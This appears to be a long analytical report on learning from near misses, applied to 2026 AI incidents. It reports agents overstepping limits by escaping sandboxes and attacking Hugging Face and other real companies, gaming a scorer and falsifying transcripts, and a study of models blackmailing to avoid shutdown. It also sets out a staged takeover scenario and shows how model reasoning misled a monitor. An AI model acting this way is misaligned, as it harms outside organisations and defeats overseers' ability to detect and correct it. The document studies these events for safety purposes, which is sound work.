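This is useful to anyone who writes incident reports, but it also means a writer can make readers more cautious without giving them a better reason to be. The experiments show how to increase precaution, but whether more precaution is correct depends on the actual risk. Researchers can specify that risk in a scenario, but nobody knows it for most AI incidents.

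In *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian*, de Wolf, Robinson and colleagues (2024) studied a real near miss. Interviewers telephoned 871 people in flood-prone areas of Florida in late August and early September 2019, when forecasts showed the storm could still hit the state. Dorian missed, and 255 of the same households answered again several months later. Average worry about flooding had fallen from 2.6 to 2.4, but concern about the consequences, the perceived probability of a flood and the expected cost of repairs had not changed significantly.

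Worry fell with no clear change in perceived probability, as Dillon and Tinsley would predict. But the study surveyed people as a major hurricane approached and the same people months after it had gone. They would probably have worried less by then anyway, and there was no comparison group that had never faced the storm.

### What a written scenario leaves out

Written scenarios isolate a cause more cleanly than real accidents can. The versions differ only in how the story ends, and researchers assign readers to them at random, so a difference in ratings must come from the ending.

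These experiments are much less useful for predicting what engineers will do at work. A participant reads a page or two alone, cannot ask for another test, and bears no responsibility if the spacecraft is lost. Engineers can spend months on an anomaly with colleagues who disagree with them, and they can run more tests. Morton Thiokol's engineers, for example, could test cold O-rings in a laboratory. The effect also appeared among NASA staff, which shows that expertise alone doesn't remove it, but they were still reading a story.

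Organizations could also do worse than individuals, since pressure from schedules and budgets favors the reassuring interpretation. Tinsley has written that dysfunctional leadership sometimes keeps organizations from learning from near misses, but that more basic psychological causes also contribute. Experiments on individuals can test the psychological causes, but they can't show how much each kind of cause contributes inside a company.

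Airline records provide some evidence from real organizations. Peter Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley used data from 1990 to 2007 and found that American airlines did learn from near misses, but only when the event fit a recognized category and people knew that this category had caused accidents before. Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* describes the result as a warning about all other near misses. The finding is rather discouraging for AI, because few kinds of AI misbehavior fit an agreed category and even fewer have already caused a recognized accident.

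### How a deviation becomes the norm

In March 2000 a Southwest Airlines jet landing at Burbank, California, went through a metal blast fence at the end of the runway, crossed a street and stopped near a gas station. The pilots had used a steep, fast approach that had worked before, even though the runway was short for a Boeing 737. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley cite this as a case of the normalization of deviance, in which people come to accept a departure from a standard because nothing terrible has followed.

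The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of how NASA came to accept damage to the Space Shuttle's O-rings. She found in the records that the same sequence recurred for years. Engineers noticed damage and officially acknowledged that the risk was higher than they had thought. They then analyzed the evidence and formally classified the damage as an acceptable risk, and the Shuttle flew. The next time, they compared new damage with what they had already accepted instead of the original design, which allowed none. Vaughan rejected the popular explanation that managers knowingly broke safety rules to keep to a schedule.

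Vaughan also explained why the evidence looked weaker at the time than it does now. Some of it was mixed, because flights without damage followed flights with damage, and some was weak, because the record cold of January 1985 seemed unlikely to recur. By late 1985 engineers had also come to expect damage as routine. She argued that each decision followed the procedures and seemed reasonable to the people making it, so more conscientious people would not have prevented the disaster.

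Her theory has to be applied with care, because organizations also have good reasons to relax standards. Designers often set a conservative limit when they know little, and operating experience can show that it was too strict. If every accepted deviation counted as normalization of deviance, the term would also cover cases where people had correctly learned that something was safe. A fairer test is whether people relaxed the standard because they understood the mechanism or only because earlier deviations had not caused an accident. NASA's engineers had analyses and experiments to justify flying, but they could not explain what determined how deep the erosion would go.

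AI developers could apply the same test to their own habits. Suppose a coding agent regularly works around a blocked tool, and reviewers approve the results because the code is fine. After a few months the workaround is normal. The reviewers may have learned that these particular workarounds are harmless, but they haven't learned what the agent would do if the only way around a block were through another company's server.

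### Learning from one event, or none

*Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991), by James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz, describes two ways organizations can learn about events they rarely experience. One is to learn more from a single event by examining many aspects of it, not only the outcome, and by having people with different interests and views interpret it. The other is to study events that did not happen. These include "near-histories", such as a collision that two aircraft only just avoided, and hypothetical histories, which people construct with models and simulations. The NRC uses event trees to construct detailed hypothetical histories from real events.

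March and his colleagues saw the same ambiguity in near-histories that the National Academy of Engineering later found in precursors. An organization could see "the reality of danger in the guise of safety", or the reverse, and they thought it was unclear which lesson the organization should emphasize.

Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley met the same difficulty in a month of data from four American airports. No aircraft collided while taxiing, but pairs of aircraft came within three seconds of a possible collision 40 times:

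| Airport | Events | Aircraft interactions | Events per 100,000 interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York (JFK) | 8 | 148,883 | 5.4 |
| Atlanta | 21 | 253,360 | 8.3 |
| Minneapolis–St. Paul | 6 | 64,607 | 9.3 |
| Memphis | 5 | 16,433 | 30.4 |

Atlanta had the most events, and the researchers asked whether this meant a greater risk of collision or more skill at moving aircraft close together. Converting the counts to rates removes some of the ambiguity, since Memphis then stands out and Atlanta looks ordinary. (Georgetown University puts Atlanta's rate 31% above that of Minneapolis–St. Paul, but these counts make it about 11% lower.) Answering the question about skill would require looking at individual events to see whether the crews and controllers knew how close the aircraft were.

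March and his colleagues also distinguished between reliable and valid organizational learning. Learning is reliable if people share a stable interpretation of what happened, and valid if the interpretation helps them understand and predict events. An organization's learning can have either quality without the other. For example, if a company's staff all agree that an incident was a configuration error, they can act quickly and consistently even if they are wrong.

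### Will a warning shot lead to precaution?

In debates about AI, a warning shot is an incident that exposes a serious danger to the public but does little enough harm that people still have time to respond. Nobody has to intend it as a warning. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test in July 2026, many people were using the term within days, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026). OpenAI was using it too by late August, according to *Hugging Face Incident a “Warning Shot” to the World* (Muncaster, 2026).

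Some early writers on AI risk doubted there would be any warning shots. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described an AI system that behaves well while it is weak and turns against people only when they can no longer stop it. Others reply that developers replace their models every few months, so a model with hostile goals would have less reason to wait. They also argue that models are much better at some tasks than others, so one might try something ambitious and fail in public. The break-in supports at least the weaker claim that AI systems can do serious unauthorized things before they are capable of a catastrophe.

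People who expect a warning shot to help argue that governments usually respond to a demonstrated failure better than they prepare for a predicted one. An incident also gives legislators something specific to regulate. The history of nuclear power offers some support for this view. The stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977 caused no harm and led to very few changes at other plants, whereas the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island led owners across the industry to change equipment and procedures.

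The same comparison can support the pessimists, since the changes came only after a serious accident. Pessimists expect an AI incident without deaths or large losses to seem too abstract to most voters, and they expect companies to fix the particular flaw and carry on as before. They also worry that the public may stop listening if advocates describe every odd transcript as a warning shot and nothing worse follows. Researchers who think the danger is great may be tempted to exaggerate ambiguous evidence, which would make this more likely.

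Writers soon offered both a vulnerable and a resilient interpretation of the break-in. Booth wrote that the immediate consequences were limited but that similar behavior inside a hospital or a power grid could have done much more harm. This is a hypothetical history, and its value depends on how similar the access and barriers in a hospital would be. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, argued that OpenAI had simply failed to restrict the agents properly, and that commentators had panicked because they accepted the industry's claims about how powerful its products are. Higgins may be right about the cause, but inadequate restrictions are a latent condition and so a reason to take the event seriously.

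### What people did between July and December 2026

Employees of AI companies were among the first to respond. On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed its role, more than 1,100 of them published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

On August 18, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. In October, Anthropic suspended live internet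 access for all its internal evaluations after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites.

The September pause suggests that OpenAI had become more cautious. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces a New York Times report that executives dismissed two employees' concerns about monitoring months before the break-in. After the break-in, OpenAI stopped its most important work for 11 days over an apparently smaller event. But the September event shows that the measures OpenAI had taken by then did not keep its models off the internet. Both pauses were short, and OpenAI and Anthropic each announced new flagship models in November.

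Government responses were slower and mostly unfinished by early December. The Federal Trade Commission subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, seeking documents on safety incidents among other things, according to CBS News. California sued OpenAI on November 16, and the Los Angeles Times reports that the state called the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If a court agrees, developers will have a financial reason to act on precursors, though they may also become more reluctant to write about them.

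In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development. It had not become law by early December. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes a general pause. He proposed narrower measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), including outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. According to Axios, White House adviser David Sacks called this plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would serve the companies it was supposed to control.

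This is more than the strongest pessimists would have predicted for an incident in which nobody died. It also fits the research on vulnerable near misses, because the break-in had an identifiable victim, which had gone to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. But most of the measures that had taken effect came from companies themselves, and many concerned internet access, the weakness the incidents had exposed.

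It is uncertain how much of the response the break-in caused. The link is clearest for California's lawsuit, which is about the attack itself. A letter with 1,100 signatures may have been in preparation before July 21, and the bill's sponsors may have wanted a ban anyway. AI models were also improving quickly in these months, which could have increased support for regulation even without an incident.

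It is also a single episode, and researchers cannot observe how late 2026 would have gone without the break-in. They could learn more from a collection of AI incidents that varied in how much harm they did and how visible that harm was, if it included some that nobody responded to.

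## Reports of AI incidents: early signals and what followed

The Hugging Face break-in had precursors. For two months beforehand, OpenAI's agents had been finding ways around the limits on what they could reach, and staff noticed at least three times. OpenAI gave the dates in the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), so outsiders can examine this incident somewhat as the NRC examines events at a nuclear plant.

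### Two months of signals

The agents worked in sandboxes, many without internet access, but could install software packages from a shared internal service. On May 8, during training, one agent got a spreadsheet task that depended on online files. It couldn't reach them, so the task was impossible, which OpenAI had not intended. The agent tried to reach the internet through the package service and failed.

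On May 12, an agent that lacked a different file left a note on the service asking for someone to upload it. Other agents found such notes the next day and began to write their own, turning the service into an improvised message board. Also on May 13, an agent looking for the same file searched Hugging Face with a login token that was already public. By May 26, agents had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet, helped partly by information on the message board.

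| Date (2026) | What the agents did | Who noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 8 | Tried to reach the internet and failed | Apparently nobody | Nothing |
| May 12–13 | Started the message board; one agent used a Hugging Face login | Apparently nobody | Nothing |
| May 26 | Reached the internet | An internal team, at about this time | OpenAI describes no response |
| June 26–27 | Took administrator control of the package service and scanned the internal network | A monitoring tool, then on-call responders | Let the test continue |
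| July 4–5 | Overloaded the service until it failed | Monitoring systems, then responders, who found the takeover | Took the service offline, canceled the agents' logins and blocked the flaw |
| July 7 | | | Resumed cybersecurity tests |

The alert on June 27 was ambiguous because scanning a network is fairly ordinary in a hacking exercise. It concerned ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to turn a known weakness in a program into a working attack. The responders worked out that agents were using the message board, and using the package service to move through the network, but advised that there was no need to stop the test.

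The evidence on July 5 was much clearer. Agents had created their own account on the service and had been running commands there for about a week. OpenAI repaired the flaw within two days and reported it to the company that makes the software. But the leaders responsible for incident response didn't grasp the importance of the message board, and the tests resumed with equally persistent agents and tasks that were still impossible.

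After the DC-10's cargo door came off over Windsor, the NTSB asked for vents that would help no matter why a door opened. OpenAI could have taken a similar precaution on July 5 by cutting the tests off from the shared service, which would have helped against any flaw the agents found next, but it didn't do so until July 20, after the attack.

Stopping the test on June 27 might not have been enough. The agents that started the next message board, on July 8, had trained while the first board and the route to the internet were open. OpenAI thinks training rewarded some of this behavior, and ending one test does not undo training. So the signals in May, though the weakest, may have been the most valuable to act on.

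### The attack and its discovery

On July 9 an agent reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the package service. The next day another agent found 14 Hugging Face logins in a public dataset and posted them on the new message board. On July 11 agents ran their first commands on one of Hugging Face's production servers, and less than 13 hours later they had administrator access to several groups of machines. By July 13 they had run code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also altered a private repository, but the change never reached Hugging Face's product.

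OpenAI didn't notice any of this while it was happening. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected.

OpenAI found the connection to Hugging Face while responding to a July 19 alert about a break-in to its own research systems. Agents had been able to read 956 secrets stored there, including credentials belonging to the company's monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. During the response, OpenAI also found Hugging Face logins among files that agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed on July 20 that it had already replaced two of those logins during its own response, and the two companies realized that they were probably investigating the same incident.

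OpenAI learned about the attack a week after it ended, by following up a separate intrusion. It might have found out anyway, because Hugging Face had come across the address of OpenAI's package service, but this is a poor record for the company's own monitoring.

Axios concluded that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Hindsight makes the June 27 alert look clearer than it was, and judging the responders fairly would require knowing how many similar alerts they handled that month and how many led to nothing. But by the July 5 discovery, agents had taken over a company system that they were only supposed to download packages from. That would have been a serious finding even if nobody had ever attacked Hugging Face.

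### What outside investigators could see

OpenAI let in outside investigators while its own inquiry was ongoing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent staff members Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, along with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between July 29 and August 16, and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

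Their evidence was mainly more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. Three people could not read all of that in the time they had, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also had almost no transcripts from before July 7. The events in May and the July 19 intrusion were outside their scope, and they did not check the claims in OpenAI's report. The chronology of early signals therefore relies on OpenAI's own account.

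METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published version. METR states that, apart from the cases it notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. It also admits that some of its editorial decisions were influenced by not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators. The NTSB doesn't have this problem because it can investigate a crash without the airline's consent.

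OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them used the main message board between July 8 and 13, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR estimates that the attack accounted for roughly 60% of the messages and files on the board. METR studied only agents that had used the board, so its data can't be used to explain why most agents never did.

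The agents were surprisingly well organized. One of them acted as a coordinator, and while it was active it sent about 10% of the assignments on the board. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with it. Some agents took part in experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks, because the results would be useful to the others.

According to METR, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. They had quickly worked out how to produce the correct answer to any ExploitGym task without solving it, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject an answer they had reached in the wrong way. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built such a check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed.

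OpenAI's report gives a simpler account, in which the agents were trying to find or steal solutions. Either way it was reward hacking, but the remedy depends on which account is right. Hiding the solutions better would stop agents from stealing them, but it would do little about agents that already have the answers and are trying to conceal how they got them.

About 7% of the transcripts contained at least one false entry, in which an agent appeared to run one command but actually ran another. The investigators saw only small cases, which they discovered on their second-to-last day. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different logs. This matters because nearly everything known about the agents' motives comes from their transcripts.

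### Tasks that no model had solved

OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%. These tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board, so a task that no model had solved was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had.

Some of the 198 tasks may only be very difficult, but the test's creators have said that part of the test may be impossible. METR found that the agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually been given an impossible task, and the tasks that set off the events of May 8 and 12 were also impossible. This is good evidence about the mechanism, drawn from two months of training and testing rather than a single week.

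Working time probably explains part of the pattern, because an agent with an impossible task keeps working and has longer to discover a message board. OpenAI found that agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to use the board. Researchers could separate the effect of working time from that of impossibility by giving agents solvable and impossible tasks and holding the working time constant.

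Safety engineers would call the impossible tasks a latent condition. The tasks were harmless while models gave up on them, but became dangerous once OpenAI trained models that rarely give up.

### A rare coincidence, or halfway to a takeover

OpenAI describes the incident as "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that persisted for a long time, and messages that drew other agents away from their work. It has some evidence that customers were not exposed to the same danger. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and the agents ran without the usual safeguards. In preliminary experiments after the incident, models were less than a hundredth as likely to break into infrastructure when OpenAI added the instructions and software used in its customers' versions.

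But it is hard to call this combination "rare" in OpenAI's own research environment. More than a fifth of the test's tasks had never been solved by any model, OpenAI had deliberately trained for persistence, and agents had been leaving each other notes since May. These conditions were also connected. The impossible tasks led persistent agents to search their surroundings, and the search led them to the message board, so the chance of all three together was much closer to the chance of the first alone. Nearly the same combination had already occurred in late June, when agents in the same test took over the package service. OpenAI's review also found that this kind of probing increased during a training run that contributed to the model.

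Cotra, giving her own opinion rather than METR's, reached a far more alarming conclusion. She wrote that, compared with the reward hacks known six months earlier, the incident felt more than 50% of the way to a full AI takeover. Those earlier cases mostly involved single agents that edited a test or opened an answer file. She compared them with the July incident on several dimensions, including how many agents cooperated, how ambitious their aims were and how much they deceived.

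She also described how a takeover might follow. Written out as an accident sequence, with the incident itself as the first two steps, it looks like this:

| Step | Observed or conjectured |
|---|---|
| 1. Many agents communicate without permission and cooperate on an aim their developer didn't intend | Observed |
| 2. They break into outside systems and their developer's own | Observed |
| 3. They keep a hidden group of agents running inside the company | Conjectured. Agents created lasting administrator accounts, but responders removed them |
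| 4. They compromise the security and monitoring systems that could expose the group | Mostly conjectured. Agents falsified parts of some transcripts and could read credentials for a monitoring tool, but the same tool had alerted OpenAI |
| 5. They bring newer, more capable models into the group and keep them loyal to it | Conjectured. On July 19 a different model used keys that earlier agents had left behind, but nothing indicates that anyone recruited it |
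| 6. The company hands over more of its work until the group controls it and the AI systems it develops | Conjectured |
| 7. Governments and armed forces come to depend on these systems, and the group seizes power | Conjectured |

Cotra expected frontier agents to be capable of the third step within about six months, or by the end of February 2027. She did not predict a takeover by that date.

Her 50% is not a conditional accident probability either, because five steps remain. The chance of completing all five would be about 3% if each had an even chance given the steps before it, and 59% if each had a 90% chance. Nuclear analysts can look up how often emergency generators fail, but nobody has a comparable record for the barriers in this table. A few of them, such as a government's willingness to depend on AI, are political decisions.

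The conjectured steps also require agents to have lasting goals. In July the agents were trying to pass a test, and activity on the board dropped sharply by the end of July 13, after many of the runs had ended. Cotra replies that the agents were hardly trying to hide from people, because they were focused on the scorer, and that they could easily have behaved otherwise. OpenAI also found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers. This is reassuring about the agents' aims in July but less so about detection, since OpenAI took a week to discover an attack that the agents made little effort to hide from its staff.

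Cotra suspects that this may be the last clear warning, because later groups of agents could cover their tracks better. That may be true, but it is hard to test. If no similar incident comes to light, the repairs may have worked, or the agents may have become better at hiding.

The record supports a position between the two. The incident was much less of a coincidence than OpenAI's phrase suggests, because most of its causes had been present for weeks and the company's own training had strengthened some of them. Cotra's comparison is a useful measure of how fast misbehavior has grown in scale, but it relies on two points in time and gives very little evidence of how probable the remaining steps are.

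### Four incidents that nobody noticed

Anthropic, by contrast, found its incidents in old transcripts. On July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, it began to search its cybersecurity evaluation runs for cases in which Claude had reached the internet. It found three by the next day, which *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes. The search covered about 141,000 runs but missed a set of transcripts in which internet access had also been open. In August, while collecting material for METR, staff found a fourth incident among these, dating from January.

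All four happened in misconfigured hacking exercises built by the same outside company, Irregular. No one had told the models which systems were off limits. The four spanned seven runs, each with a single agent that worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours.

In four of those runs, Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company with the same name as a real one. It broke into the real company's systems, copied data and deleted records. In its reasoning, the model acknowledged that the company was real but treated it as part of the exercise.

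Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, after trying several ways to get the phone number and email address it needed for an account. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used the company's credentials to get into its database. Early in the run, Claude had noted in its reasoning that doing this on the real internet would be an actual attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026.

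An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real, although later experiments suggest that stopping there was lucky. In the January case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after it could not abort its task. Anthropic has examined this case in less depth but does not consider it more severe than the others.

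OpenAI's agents broke through a barrier, but in Anthropic's four incidents the barrier was missing because a connection was open. Anthropic's cases therefore provide no evidence that Claude can escape from a properly sealed environment. They are still useful because they show what several of Anthropic's models did when nothing stopped them. The Claude agents did not coordinate with each other, and Anthropic found no attempts to conceal what they had done. The remedy is also simpler, since closing the connection would have prevented all four incidents. OpenAI closed one route on July 5, but its agents had found another by July 9.

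In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It revised that diagnosis in September after a longer analysis.

The most worrying feature of these incidents may be how long they went unnoticed. Hugging Face detected its intruder, but the two organizations that Anthropic managed to contact in July had not detected theirs. The January incident sat unnoticed in the files for about seven months. If OpenAI had kept quiet, Anthropic might not have looked when it did, so the disclosure worked rather like the channel between airlines that was missing after the United flight near Dulles. Axios reports that in the following weeks Meta also said its models had hacked real systems during testing. These reports have clustered partly because companies have started checking for such incidents.

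Anthropic also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, with access to transcripts and staff. The initial agreement, announced on September 9, was for eight weeks and could be extended. METR does not appear to have published any findings on the four incidents by early December. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers a different subject, how much AI is speeding up the company's research. For that assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. If the same happened with the incidents, readers would have to take more of the conclusions on trust than they did with OpenAI's.

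### A ship that US forces nearly boarded

An AI system can also contribute to a near miss by giving false information, without acting itself. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated in the spring, during the war with Iran, and falsely stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that the story depends on anonymous sources. *“Entirely False” Cargo Identification* (Brittiney V, 2026), a summary of CNN's reporting, says that an analyst asked a chatbot about the cargo and then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. That second step may have done as much damage as the first, since officers have reason to trust a document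 that looks vetted. Aircraft were already in the air when officials looked into the report, found the error and called off the operation. This was a near miss in the strict sense, because a late human check was apparently the last barrier before an armed boarding. One source told CNN that the episode "almost started a war", but a war would have required further steps, including a decision by China about how to respond. How close the boarding came depends on whether such checks are routine or one person happened to be suspicious.

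## Repeating AI incidents under controlled conditions

Accident investigators can test a door handle or an O-ring in a laboratory, but they can't return a crew to the same hour with no memory of how it ended. They can't send the aircraft back toward the Chinese ship a hundred times to see how often someone catches the false report. Researchers can do almost exactly that with an AI model, and in 2026 Anthropic did it with three of its own incidents.

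### Restarting a model partway through a run

A language model carries nothing from one step of a run to the next except the text in front of it, so a copy that gets the same text is in the same position. Resampling takes advantage of this by restarting a model from a chosen point in a recorded transcript, many times, to see how often it acts the same way. The procedure usually goes like this:

1. Researchers choose a branch point, often just before the action they want to explain, and delete everything after it.
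2. They give the model the remaining text and let it continue. If the model uses a tool, another AI model can invent a plausible result, so that the agent doesn't break into a real server again.
3. They repeat this many times from the same point.
4. A grader, usually also an AI model, records whether each continuation contains the action.
5. They change one thing in the text and repeat the whole procedure. If the action becomes much more or less common, the change probably made the difference.

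*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) shows why one transcript can mislead. The researchers studied a fictional scenario in which AI models sometimes blackmail an employee, apparently to avoid being shut down. For each of four models, they took 20 chains of written reasoning that led to blackmail and restarted the model 100 times at each sentence. Some chains included lines such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which seem to state the model's motive, but removing these lines had almost no effect on whether the model chose blackmail. Sentences in which the model formed a plan had more effect. The models often rewrote a deleted idea a few sentences later, so the researchers had to keep removing it before they could measure its effect.

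A resampling rate resembles the NRC's conditional accident probability, but the NRC has to calculate its figure from an event tree, so the figure omits any path that isn't in the tree. Researchers who rerun a model don't need to list its possible choices in advance or assume that its errors are independent.

Repeated trials measure how often the model misbehaves, which is only part of the path to harm. Anthropic could give Claude Haiku 4.5 the blank police form a thousand times and learn how often it invents a witness. Whether a detective would believe the tip depends on people and software outside the model, so estimating that likelihood would still require an event tree or a guess.

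Researchers can also test some safety barriers on the original incident, which the NRC can't do with a different generator after an emergency. Anthropic gave its incident transcripts to an AI monitor that had not been used in those tests. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Claude Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

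### A decision to stop that rarely recurred

In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that the internal research model, the newest of the three models, had stopped its own attack. Anthropic said this pattern was consistent with more advanced models responding more appropriately, but cautioned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison.

In the original transcript, the research model backed off after recognizing a real company. When Anthropic restarted it from the point of recognition and let it take up to ten more actions, it backed off in only 5.5% of the reruns, or about one in 18.

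The model's decision to stop depended on evidence. It never stopped when the researchers replaced the company's name with a fictitious one, and it always stopped when they inserted into its reasoning a statement that the situation was real.

How worrying the 5.5% figure is depends on what the model would have done next. If every further ten actions had given it another 5.5% chance of stopping, its chance of stopping would have been about 43% within 100 actions and about 94% within 500. But if a model that continues once is likely to keep continuing, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

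The researchers had more success when they changed the instructions to say that the model could end the task without penalty if a fault in the environment had made it impossible. The model gave up within four turns every time when it was restarted near the point where it discovered that its original target had shut down. It gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time when it was restarted later, while it was debating whether the internet was real. The option to stop is evidently more useful before the model has started looking for another way to finish.

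### Evidence that changed the reasoning but not the action

If Claude Mythos 5 published its malicious package because it believed it was in a simulation, stronger evidence that it was on the real internet should have made it more cautious.

Anthropic tested this from two points in the transcript. At action 58 the model was exploring what it could reach, and at action 67 it was about to commit to the plan. The researchers edited the preceding tool results to make the connection look more real or more fake, for example by adding real or fake certificate information, and let the model continue for five turns.

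At action 67, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 11% of reruns without the evidence of reality and about 88% with it. It took actions outside its sandbox in about 45% of reruns either way. At action 58, it did so in 74% to 89% of reruns, and neither kind of evidence changed that share significantly.

When the researchers added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so. The model therefore did take into account whether its targets were real, but it needed far more proof than it should have.

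The model may have continued partly because it was already carrying out a plan. Anthropic inserted a message reminding it to touch only the systems named in its task. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when this message was the last thing it read before acting, but in only 40% when three of its own turns came in between. A rule at the start of the run might still have worked well, since the model would have read it before committing to a plan.

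The researchers also showed each tool result from the incident, by itself, to fresh copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of the results to be likely signs of a real system, while the original model had clearly read the evidence that way only three times, in about 1% of its actions. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the copies were asked directly, while the original model didn't address the question in 27% of its actions. But it called the results part of the simulation in the other 72%, so the bias is hard to dismiss.

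### Permission mattered more than reality

Claude Opus 4.7 had a different problem, since it had already accepted that its target was a real company. Anthropic restarted it from the incident with various additions to the transcript:

| Addition to the transcript | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned, or tried to get around a login | Any action against the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% | 69% |
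| A registration record showing a business several years old | 50.0% | 16.7% | 67% |
| A banner on the company's system stating that access is not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% | 23% |
| A note in the user's turn prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

More proof that the company was real made almost no difference, as one would expect of a model that already thought so. Signs that it lacked permission made a large difference. (The percentages would fit 48 reruns per row, in which case the banner cut the number with any action from 33 to 11, too large a drop to put down to chance.)

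Without prompting, the model questioned who owned the system or whether it had permission in only 1.5% of reruns. When the researchers asked whether it had authorization, it answered yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's production system, the model acknowledged every time that the authorization did not.

A news report could describe both Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 as AI agents that attacked real systems during a test. But clearly stating which systems were off limits would probably have stopped Opus 4.7, while Mythos 5 might have needed frequent reminders or a barrier that didn't depend on its judgment.

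### How the diagnosis changed

Anthropic's July diagnosis of an operational failure relied heavily on what the models had written. The models described the internet as simulated, so the company concluded that they believed this. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based solely on Claude's own statements.

The new diagnosis adds two faults in the models. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other is recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Sealing the test environment would have prevented the incidents but left these tendencies in place as a latent condition that could lead to another incident the next time a barrier failed.

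Opus 4.7 attacked a company it knew to be real without checking whether it was allowed to, which is strong evidence of recklessness. It is less clear whether Mythos 5 privately knew better than it wrote. The rate at which it admitted possible harm rose from 13% to 27% when the researchers described a question as a private note that operators would not read. Tools for reading its internal activity also showed hints of unspoken doubt, but these tools can produce false explanations. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest.

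Some of the best evidence for a fault in Mythos 5 came from repeating part of its training. Anthropic had trained two versions of the model, one of them on tasks meant to teach appropriate boundaries. For example, the model was rewarded for accepting that a legitimate obstacle had made a task impossible. Early evidence suggested that such tasks might make the model lazier, and employees found the version trained without them more usable, so Anthropic released that version.

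It now regards this as a mistake. In a later experiment, researchers resumed training from a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training, and used a wider range of these tasks. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with about 4.1 for the released model. Both models faced the same kinds of test, so a badly built environment can't explain the difference.

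### Rebuilding the scenario from the beginning

Resampling starts from a transcript in which something has already gone partly wrong, so a model may misbehave only because it is continuing that transcript. To learn how often models misbehave from a fresh start, Anthropic built a simulated hacking exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems. Another AI model, acting as an automated auditor, simulated the environment and tried to elicit bad behavior.

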